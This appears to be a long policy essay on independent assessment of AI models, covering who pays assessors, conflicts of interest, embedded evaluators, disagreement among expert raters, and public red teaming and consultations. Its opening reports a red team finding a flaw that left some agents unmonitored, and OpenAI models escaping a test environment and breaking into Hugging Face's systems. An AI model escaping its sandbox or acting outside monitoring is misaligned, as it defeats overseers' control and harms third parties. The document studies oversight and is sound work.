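In March, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools, often without a person checking each step. The employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about, including one that left some agents' actions unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that one in less than 24 hours, and METR published its findings.

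Publishing the criticism doesn't seem to have harmed METR. That summer, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate. OpenAI planned a two-day visit but agreed to two more visits after early drafts of the report raised questions, so the assessors spent six days on site. According to the published report, they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

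These cases show that a developer can tolerate public criticism, at least when it comes from a well-known organization and concerns faults the developer wants to fix. Anthropic had invited METR to look for weaknesses in an internal system, and closing them required little sacrifice. OpenAI's break-in was already public, so keeping investigators out would have looked worse than letting them in. Stronger evidence would be a developer inviting back an assessor who had publicly urged it to delay a profitable model.

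The cases also come from assessors who kept their access. If a developer stopped inviting someone because of a critical report, the confidentiality agreement would still apply and might prevent that person from explaining what had happened. A lack of public complaints is therefore weak evidence that nobody has been penalized for criticizing a developer.

People can also test a released model and report its faults without signing anything. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and independent databases. Nine allowed reporters to disclose a flaw publicly, but only three allowed them to stay anonymous, including Anthropic's but not Google's or either of OpenAI's. Many researchers also didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed. These outsiders are freer to talk than contracted testers, but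 they see a model only after its release, so their warnings can't affect that release.

### Who pays the inspector: evidence from Gujarat

The best evidence on whether changing how inspectors are paid changes their reports comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In 2013 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results of a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants.

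About half the plants continued as before. For the others, the researchers and the state regulator changed several rules at once. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent independent technicians to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable audit.

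In the old arrangement, as in AI testing, the company under inspection chose the inspector, paid the fee and decided whether to rehire them. The experiment shows that this can corrupt reports on a large scale, even in a system meant to catch violations. It also gives reason to doubt that a flat fee is enough to keep inspectors honest, because they still want the next contract.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI assessors, though. A second technician can check a reading from a plant's chimney, but there is no similar check on an expert's opinion of how much a model would help a novice make a weapon, so auditing the auditors would be harder. Gujarat's auditors also sold a routine service in a crowded market, where a plant could easily find someone more accommodating. AI assessors are few and depend more on their reputations, so they should be less likely to invent results.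 They might still choose a milder word or leave out a doubtful result, and nobody yet knows how often that happens.

The researchers also introduced the changes together, so the main comparison can't show how much the common fund would have helped without the repeat measurements. A developer that paid into a common fund but had no one repeat the tests might get a much smaller improvement.

### When disclosing a conflict backfires

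Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a conflict of interest, and most proposals include it. An experiment published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore shows how it can go wrong. Volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each had an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

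| What the adviser gained from | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| A high estimate, and the volunteer didn't know | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high estimate, and the volunteer knew | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure made the biased advisers exaggerate by a further $4. The volunteers who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more, but by less than $3 extra, so their estimates still rose. Advisers earned more with disclosure, and the people they advised earned less. The researchers suggested that disclosure made advisers feel entitled to exaggerate, since they had given fair warning, and that some also exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

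The experiment used small sums, anonymous advisers and a jar that the volunteers couldn't open. A developer's staff can check a red teamer's findings by rerunning the prompts, so disclosure is unlikely to mislead them much about whether an attack works. People who read a system card are more like the volunteers. If they learn that the developer paid an assessor, they still don't know whether to discount the conclusion slightly or ignore it.

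Disclosing a conflict of interest is still useful if somebody acts on it, for example by giving the test to a different expert. It does much less good if the developer only mentions the conflict in a footnote and uses the expert's rating unchanged.

### A standard written by assessors

The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, SecureBio and six other organizations founded in December 2025, has issued AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarize it, assessors need enough model access, computing power and time to do a thorough job, and control over the evaluation's scope and methods and how the results are presented. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard also calls for assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and for their payment not to depend on the results.

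OpenAI already claims to meet the last condition. Its publication clause is harder to reconcile with assessors' control over how they present results, since an assessor who needs approval for the text doesn't have the final word on it. The two would be compatible if the contract let OpenAI refuse approval only on its stated grounds for review, confidentiality and accuracy. A review deadline would also help, because a report that appears six months after a release is much less useful.

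AEF-1 would bring every assessor closer to the terms that METR has obtained for itself. Judging by Gujarat, the weakness of AEF-1 is that the developer still chooses the assessor. Payment that doesn't depend on results gives little reassurance to an assessor who expects not to be hired again after a harsh report. The requirement to disclose financial dependence has the limits that the coin experiment suggests, unless somebody sets a maximum level of dependence.

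### Shares, revenue and the size of the field

Brundage and colleagues recommend that nobody who leads an audit should directly own shares in the company under audit, and that everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold. They stop short of a complete ban because it might exclude too many qualified people. A former employee with shares could still work on a narrow technical question under someone else's direction.

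This compromise is sensible but easy to get around. As the researchers acknowledge, the lead auditor could be a figurehead while a shareholder does most of the work. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. A signature gives the lead a personal reason to check a subcontractor's work, but she can only check work she understands, and she may not understand a virology test if someone else is the team's only virologist.

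Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on one client. In other industries, the warning level is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. AI assessors would struggle to stay below that. An assessor whose income came equally from six developers would get about 17% from each. To get below 10%, it would need at least 11 clients of equal size, or a lot of income from other work. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit may have to be higher for AI. With so few frontier developers, a limit can't reduce dependence much unless some of the money comes from elsewhere.

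They therefore called for urgent research into other ways to pay, with progress by the end of 2026. The options they list include insurers, funds run by regulators, an industry levy, and business customers in high-risk sectors. They don't recommend any yet because there is little evidence on which works best. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that assess AI models, so they would benefit from more auditing. But the paper also calls for stricter rules on their own shares and income, which wouldn't obviously increase their profits.

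### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside assessors permanently, with desks, company laptops and access similar to that of its own risk staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent assessors employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues, who call the arrangement an embedded assessment, report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

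Embedding assessors with a developer addresses a weakness in testing before release. An assessor who can only send prompts to a finished model has to trust the developer about everything else, such as how it trained the model and whether anyone reads the alarms from its monitoring systems, but an embedded assessor can check these things. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a right for assessors to take serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board. Continuous access also prevents a developer from inviting assessors only when it expects a good result.

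Amodei's list of what Anthropic could remove from reports is narrower than the right OpenAI had in the Hugging Face investigation. How much Anthropic could remove in practice depends on how it interprets "commercially sensitive", since most bad news about a product is commercially sensitive in the ordinary sense. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to state whether a removal affects their conclusions, so that readers would at least know when something important is missing.

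Embedding could make assessors less independent in another way. Someone who has eaten lunch with a team for a year will find it harder to call their work negligent. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors, making them wait before taking a job with the developer or one of its rivals, and having colleagues who aren't embedded review the findings. They point to inspectors who work permanently in American nuclear plants, large banks and slaughterhouses. Those inspectors are a less reassuring precedent because they work for the government, which chooses and pays them, while an embedded assessor is at an AI company because the company agreed to it.

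Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, are more critical. They argue that assessments on developers' terms will encourage people to think of independent evaluation as a service to developers. They report that, after the September pledges, Anthropic joined with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice, and that tension over publishing findings has already arisen. Some of them run their own evaluation business, so they have a commercial interest too, but a consulting firm has an obvious reason to keep a large technology company happy. The rules that Brundage and colleagues propose would require such a firm to keep auditing strictly separate from its other services.

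### Protection from lawsuits, and laws that require audits

Some testers hesitate because they fear a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues recommend that contracts include a safe harbor, a promise that the developer won't take legal action over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. They also want exceptions to the confidentiality rules so that testers keep the right to report serious dangers to the authorities. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, already recommends that organizations make a similar promise to people who look for flaws in their computer systems.

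A safe harbor would be a small burden for developers and would help individual red teamers most, since they have no legal department. It wouldn't stop a developer from leaving them off the next invitation list, and no contract clause easily could, because the developer can always say it needed different expertise.

Laws could remove some of the developer's discretion. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by federally licensed organizations. California has created an official designation for independent verifiers, who must demonstrate their expertise and independence, but doesn't require anyone to use them.

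The Illinois law requires a developer to "retain" an auditor, which normally means choosing and paying one. Gujarat's plants were in the same position before the experiment, and their mandatory annual audits were mostly worthless as evidence of whether a plant broke the rules.

Legislators could copy more of what worked there. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and an official body could draw an assessor at random from those qualified in each field. With three qualified biology assessors, each would have a one-in-three chance of the next contract, whatever it had reported in the last one. This would remove the $30,000 cost of a harsh report in the earlier example. Another of the three could repeat a sample of the tests, filling the role of Gujarat's technicians.

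This would be easiest in cybersecurity, which has many established testing firms, and hardest in fields where only one or two organizations are competent. It would also disrupt the long relationships that let an assessor learn how a developer's systems work, so an embedded assessor might need a term of several years, with the official body choosing the successor. Developers would probably resist, because they could no longer pick the people they trust with their secrets. They could reasonably ask for a right to reject an assessor who also works for a rival, as long as they had to give the reason publicly.

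## How far experts agree, and whom they speak for

Choosing an assessor at random removes one reason to bias a report, but another, equally honest assessor might have reached a different conclusion. Likewise, another doctor might have written a different rubric. It is hard to say whose views a developer's experts represent without knowing how often experts in the same field agree. Researchers have measured this several times and found agreement ranging from very poor to good.

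### Four measurements of agreement

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), mostly at Stanford, had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers that GPT-5 and three other models gave to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. After training together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist independently scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm. The reliability of their scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the quality, below the usual minimum of 0.40.

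Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) reported an agreement score of 0.77 in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, which checked VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots treat users at risk of suicide. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. They rated five aspects of the chatbot's behavior as best practice, suboptimal, potentially very harmful, or not relevant.

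The two teams' main figures are different statistics. Jafari and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. It was 0.269 for all eight qualities together, so about 27% of the variation came from the answers and 73% from the raters and error.

Bentley and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

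alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 17% of the ratings they shared. Given how often the clinicians used each category, two ratings picked at random would have differed 72% of the time. That gives an alpha of 1 − 0.17/0.72 = 0.76, or 0.77 with unrounded figures. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

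OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable, which OpenAI called "fair" reliability. It published only this raw rate, without an alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, or the share of answers rated desirable, which is needed to estimate one. If clinicians rated half the answers desirable, they would agree by chance 50% of the time, and 74% agreement would correspond to an alpha of about 0.48. If they rated 80% desirable, they would agree by chance 68% of the time, and the same 74% would correspond to an alpha of only about 0.19.

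HealthBench's creators used macro-F1, because most of its answers met the criterion in question. A lazy physician who marked every criterion "met" would have agreed with colleagues about 77% of the time. To calculate macro-F1, researchers treat one set of verdicts as correct and score the other set separately on "met" and "not met":

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". As Zheng and colleagues explain, both verdicts count equally, however rare one of them is. A physician who always answered "met" would get 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", or 0.44 overall. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports macro-F1 between physicians of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the subject of the conversation, and disagreement on 22.5% of cases.

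Converting all the figures to Krippendorff's alpha makes the comparison fairer. The first two below come from the researchers, and the other two are rough conversions.

| Study | What the experts judged | Published agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Single answers, scored from 1 to 5 | 0.087 to 0.295 (intraclass correlation) | 0.15 |
| Bentley and colleagues | Whole conversations, sorted into four categories | 0.77 (alpha) | 0.77 |
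| OpenAI | Answers, desirable or undesirable | 71% to 77% of verdicts | about 0.1 to 0.5 |
| HealthBench | Whether an answer met one criterion | 77.5% of cases | about 0.36 |

So the choice of statistic explains little of the gap between the two mental-health studies.

### Why two panels of clinicians differed so much

Part of the gap probably comes from the answers being rated. Measured agreement is higher when a set contains both excellent and terrible answers. Suppose that raters' errors have a variance of 0.64 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the answers are spread evenly over the scale, their true quality has a variance of 2, and the intraclass correlation is 2 / 2.64, or 0.76. If the answers are all fairly similar, with a variance of 0.24, the correlation falls to 0.27, even though the raters are just as careful.

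Ratings varied widely in Bentley and colleagues' study, where clinicians rated 31% of the behavior best practice and 24% potentially very harmful. The answers in Jafari and colleagues' study were more alike on some qualities. One psychiatrist's average was above 4.7 out of 5 on both harm scales. The paper calls 5 the best score in one place and the most harmful in another, so it is unclear whether that psychiatrist thought nearly all the answers were harmless or dangerous. Either way, averages that high left little room for scores to differ between answers.

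The rubrics also differed. VERA-MH's clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, while Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists placed each answer on a scale. The difference mattered most for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a chatbot states its limits. One psychiatrist gave a high score only if the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the answers a 2. Another only required the chatbot to suggest professional help and not claim to offer therapy. The lenient psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the strict one gave 163 of those a 2. Alpha for this quality was −0.203.

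VERA-MH's rubric decides in advance that a chatbot should say it is an AI. Clinicians must rate one that doesn't as "suboptimal", whatever they think of the rule. Its developers consulted clinical guidelines, outside clinicians, AI companies and people with experience of suicidal thoughts before deciding. This is a reasonable way to write a rubric, but it means that the 0.77 agreement score partly measures how clearly they wrote it. A clinician who considers the reminder cold and unhelpful would still apply the rule, and the data would not record her objection.

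The raters also differed. Jafari and colleagues picked psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks. Bentley and colleagues' six clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the mental-health company that developed VERA-MH, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The company had an interest in high agreement because it was using the clinicians' ratings to validate its automated test. Even so, when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

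Researchers could find out how much each of these differences matters by having both panels rate the same answers with both rubrics, but nobody seems to have done this. If Spring Health's clinicians also disagreed about boundaries when they used the Stanford rubric, their high agreement on their own rubric would be due more to that rubric than to their shared workplace.

In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28% of cases when the conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain. Doctors apparently agree fairly well about what to say when medical knowledge is uncertain, but they fill gaps in a patient's story differently. One of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists described the same problem: "I might imagine a different person than you do." Adding the patient's age and history to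 the test cases should therefore remove some disagreement with little effort, but not most of it, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

Some of this disagreement comes from individual experts being inconsistent, but the share is unknown because neither the HealthBench physicians nor the Stanford study's psychiatrists judged the same case twice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites research in which pathologists who re-examined the same borderline breast biopsy repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

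### What an average does to a real disagreement

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the three psychiatrists afterwards and concluded that they had different ideas of good care. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. The third wanted answers to take account of the user's culture and be open about the limits of AI. The interviews are weaker evidence than the ratings, because people often invent reasons for what they have already done. But carelessness can't easily explain giving a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers.

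If one psychiatrist rates an answer 4 and another rates it 2, the average is 3, which neither thinks is right. The average also depends on who is on the panel. Two lenient psychiatrists who give a 4 and a strict one who gives a 2 average 3.3, while one lenient and two strict psychiatrists average 2.7, so an answer that needs a 3 would pass with the first panel and fail with the second. Using the median discourages raters from exaggerating, but it widens the gap between the panels, because the first panel's score becomes 4 and the second's becomes 2.

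Suppose that 60% of psychiatrists would insist on a reminder that the chatbot is an AI. If a developer hires three at random and follows the majority of them, there is a 35% chance that it won't require the reminder. With 15 psychiatrists the chance is 21%, and with 101 it is about 2%. These figures assume a random sample, and self-selection could make them worse.

Averaging can also erase preferences altogether. Suppose that three psychiatrists rank three replies to a user in distress:

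| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-first psychiatrist | Cautious | Warm | Culturally specific |
| Engagement-focused psychiatrist | Warm | Culturally specific | Cautious |
| Culture-focused psychiatrist | Culturally specific | Cautious | Warm |

Two out of three psychiatrists prefer the cautious reply to the warm one, two out of three prefer the warm one to the culturally specific one, and two out of three prefer the culturally specific one to the cautious one. A reward model has to give each reply a single score, and no three scores can match all three majority preferences. The best fit gives every reply the same score, so the model would learn nothing about which to prefer, although each psychiatrist had a clear opinion. Real rankings are rarely this symmetrical, but the example shows how strong disagreement can produce the same scores as indifference.

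More raters make an average more stable. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.269, the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.525, matching the figure Jafari and colleagues reported. Reaching 0.75, the researchers' threshold for excellent, would take nine psychiatrists, or 32 for boundaries alone. Two panels that large from the same profession would produce nearly the same average, but it would be a compromise that few of the panelists hold.

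### Telling facts from values

The usual advice is to leave facts, such as a safe dose, to experts and to let people decide for themselves how much risk to take. If two experts would still disagree after accepting the same probabilities, their dispute is about how much risk to take, and more expertise won't settle it.

Suppose that of 1,000 distressed users, a reminder that the chatbot is an AI leads 30 more to seek professional help and 20 more to close the chat and get no help. A psychiatrist who weighs both effects equally would include the reminder, but one who gives losing a user twice the weight of gaining a referral would leave it out, because 30 − 2 × 20 = −10. The real numbers are unknown, so the psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries might be partly about how large these effects are. If a careful trial showed that reminders drove almost nobody away, some of those who dislike them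 might change their minds.

The distinction is harder to apply to real questions. Suppose a 70-year-old woman can't walk to the shops without an anti-inflammatory drug that her doctor warned her about, and she asks a chatbot whether she can keep taking it. Suppose also that experts agree the drug raises her yearly risk of a serious stomach bleed from 1% to 3%, a fact most users couldn't work out for themselves. Whether 3% is "safe" still depends on how much she values walking. A rubric that gives points for "says the drug is unsafe for this patient" would make that decision for her. A better one would give points for stating the risk, mentioning drugs that protect the stomach, and sending her back to her doctor with the right questions.

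Even that rubric contains a value judgment. Some readers will misunderstand a 3% risk, and a blunt "don't take it" would protect them at the expense of readers who understand it. Knowing how many people misunderstand wouldn't settle how much to limit one group's choices to protect the other. The doctor should still weigh in on that question, since she has seen what a serious bleed is like and the patient probably hasn't.

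Political questions are harder still. Suppose a user asks whether a law requiring photo identification at polling stations suppresses votes. Political scientists can estimate how much such laws reduce turnout. Even if they all accepted a figure of half a percentage point, one might consider any avoidable loss unacceptable, while another might accept it for the sake of public confidence in elections. The word "suppress" already implies wrongdoing. Whether an answer mentions turnout or fraud first can also bias it, even if every sentence is true.

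The woman with the painful joints can settle the value question herself because she bears most of the risk, but no user can settle it for an election law, which affects everyone. A chatbot can present the estimates and the main positions, but somebody has to decide which positions are serious enough to include. Political scientists have no special authority to decide that, and a panel of them might lean further to one side than the electorate does.

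### Where experts and the public differ

Surveys suggest that people who work on AI see it differently from people who don't. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 people in the United States who had written AI research. The experts were significantly more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on medical care, education and the economy, according to the summary in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026).

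Loakman and Lin also ran their own survey of 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. Among practitioners, 31% thought companies should be allowed to train models on copyrighted work without the owners' consent, compared with 4% of the public. Most people in both groups were opposed. The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the 27-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. They note that practitioners have a conflict of interest, because easier access to data could help their careers.

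The surveyed experts build or study AI. A contractor from another field, such as a dermatologist who writes rubrics part-time, may agree with the public about copyright, and no comparable survey of expert contractors seems to exist. The surveys are better evidence of the views of developers' own staff, who write the contractors' instructions and decide which problems reported by red teamers to fix.

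A model can also reflect some groups' opinions better than others'. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues compared language models' answers to Pew opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. On average, the models' answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and people over 65 were among the groups the models reflected worst. Those models are long out of date. The method would still work on current ones, although a chatbot may answer a multiple-choice poll differently from how it answers a user in conversation.

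Experts are often better than the public at judging factual questions. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shruthi Shekar and colleagues had 300 laypeople rate medical answers written either by doctors or by a model, whose answers physicians had already sorted by accuracy. Participants rated even the model's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice. A developer that trained a medical chatbot only on patients' ratings could therefore end up with one that gives dangerous advice patients like.

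Patients are better judges than physicians of whether they understood a medical answer, whether it addressed their worries and whether they felt insulted, so that experiment doesn't show that physicians should decide everything about such an answer. Jafari and colleagues make a similar point about caregivers and people who provide peer support, and expect that including them would increase disagreement. Few studies have directly compared how paid experts and the people who use their work judge the same answers. Such a comparison would be easy to run for Kozak's project by asking families who have dealt with school social workers to rate the histories her team rated.

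### Publishing disagreement and using several experts

The simplest improvement is to publish how experts voted. HealthBench's public data includes 60,896 individual judgments by 186 physicians, with names removed, which let outsiders find that missing information made disagreement more likely. OpenAI's range of 71% to 77% doesn't allow that kind of analysis. Jafari and colleagues also released their data, and they recommend that every evaluation report its reliability. Few developers do this, perhaps because it would reveal which of their training data is unreliable.

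They also recommend asking experts to describe their outlook before they start, and keeping the ratings separate by outlook. A crisis hotline could then give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. A general chatbot can't do this easily, because it doesn't know whether the next user is curious or in danger.

Assigning several experts to each item works well for factual questions. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a medical test in which three senior Chinese physicians, who had not helped write the rubrics, judged each answer independently, and a fourth settled any splits. This should catch most careless mistakes. When the three split on a value question, though, the fourth physician's opinion becomes the official answer. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had exactly two judges, so most splits were ties, which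 don't show whether one doctor in ten or one in two holds the dissenting view.

When experts disagree on an item, a developer could send it to more of them and record the final count alongside the verdict. Jafari and colleagues suggest that in such cases a model should behave more conservatively or bring in a person. Bringing in a person is sensible if one is available. But one of their own psychiatrists thought that overly safe answers drive people away from help, so conservative behavior may also do harm.

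### Public red teaming

At a hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, more than 2,200 people attacked eight companies' language models, producing over 17,000 conversations. No developer's network of vetted experts was that large. However, most participants had less than an hour, and people who attend hacker conferences are not typical users.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They found that such events let the public test only systems that companies have already built, and give it no direct say in systems still in development. They also credit the events with teaching people how these models fail. Both points seem right. A teacher who discovers that a chatbot invents quotations has learned something useful, but if she thinks it shouldn't be marking essays at all, the event gives her no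 way to raise that objection.

Public events could still find faults that experts miss, such as answers that confuse people with little schooling or make no sense in a particular region. To find these, organizers would have to recruit and pay people from those groups. Developers would also have to report what they did with the findings, which they rarely do for vetted testers either.

### OpenAI's public consultation

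OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a 2025 survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on the behavior that OpenAI's Model Spec prescribes. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on matters of opinion, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec.

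On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI didn't say how often participants agreed with one another, so there is no human benchmark for it. If OpenAI compared replies two at a time, guessing would have produced 50%. OpenAI also acknowledged that the ranking model had learned from human preferences during training, which may partly explain why it agreed with people. Having the same model rank the replies without the Model Spec would show how much the document contributed.

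OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, some written by a researcher and some by a model. After internal review, it adopted some of the proposals and postponed or rejected others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI updated its guidelines on generating political content. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) lists changes on erotica and on political messages tailored to particular audiences among those that OpenAI deferred.

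OpenAI had a good argument for caution about political messages. Participants judged single replies, and one persuasive leaflet looks harmless. The danger comes from millions of leaflets, each aimed at one kind of voter, and nobody asked participants about that. But OpenAI could have explained this argument to them and asked again. It didn't show them the final proposals, and it acknowledged that it might have misinterpreted what they meant. The public could advise OpenAI through the consultation, but OpenAI still made every decision.

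In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed as well as, or better than, one trained on principles Anthropic had written itself, at least on the tests Anthropic used.

Consultations that reach more people tend to get less thought from each. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyzes a survey in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described in their own words how an AI should behave. The answers averaged 40 words, and half the participants finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes or less. The paper treats the answers as first thoughts. Someone who had spent a day hearing from doctors, patients and engineers might answer differently, but arranging that for 1,500 people would cost far more.

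### When a small pool makes sense

Some expert pools have to be small because few people know the subject. A developer checking whether a model's advice on growing a particular virus would work may find only a few dozen people in the world who have grown it. Adding 1,000 members of the public wouldn't improve the answer, and their confident guesses could outweigh the experts' judgments.

Security is another reason to keep expert panels small. The seven biosecurity experts who tested ChatGPT agent used a helpful-only version. If each person with such access had a 0.5% chance of leaking something dangerous, by accident or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak would be 3.4% with seven people and 87% with 400. Publishing the experts' full reports would carry a similar risk, because an explanation of why a protocol fails may also reveal how to fix it.

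These reasons justify a small pool only for work that requires rare knowledge or dangerous access. Virologists have to judge whether the model would save a novice six months, but other people can help decide whether that is too much. A developer could put the second question to a larger and more varied group before the test, without showing anyone a protocol, and then compare the virologists' result with the limit that group helped set.

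A developer can also choose a small pool more carefully. If only seven people can take part, it can include at least one who thinks the danger is exaggerated and one who thinks it is underrated, and ask all seven to write down the reasons for their scores before they talk to each other. Government scientists with security clearance could repeat part of the test. Neither requires showing the material to more than a few extra people.
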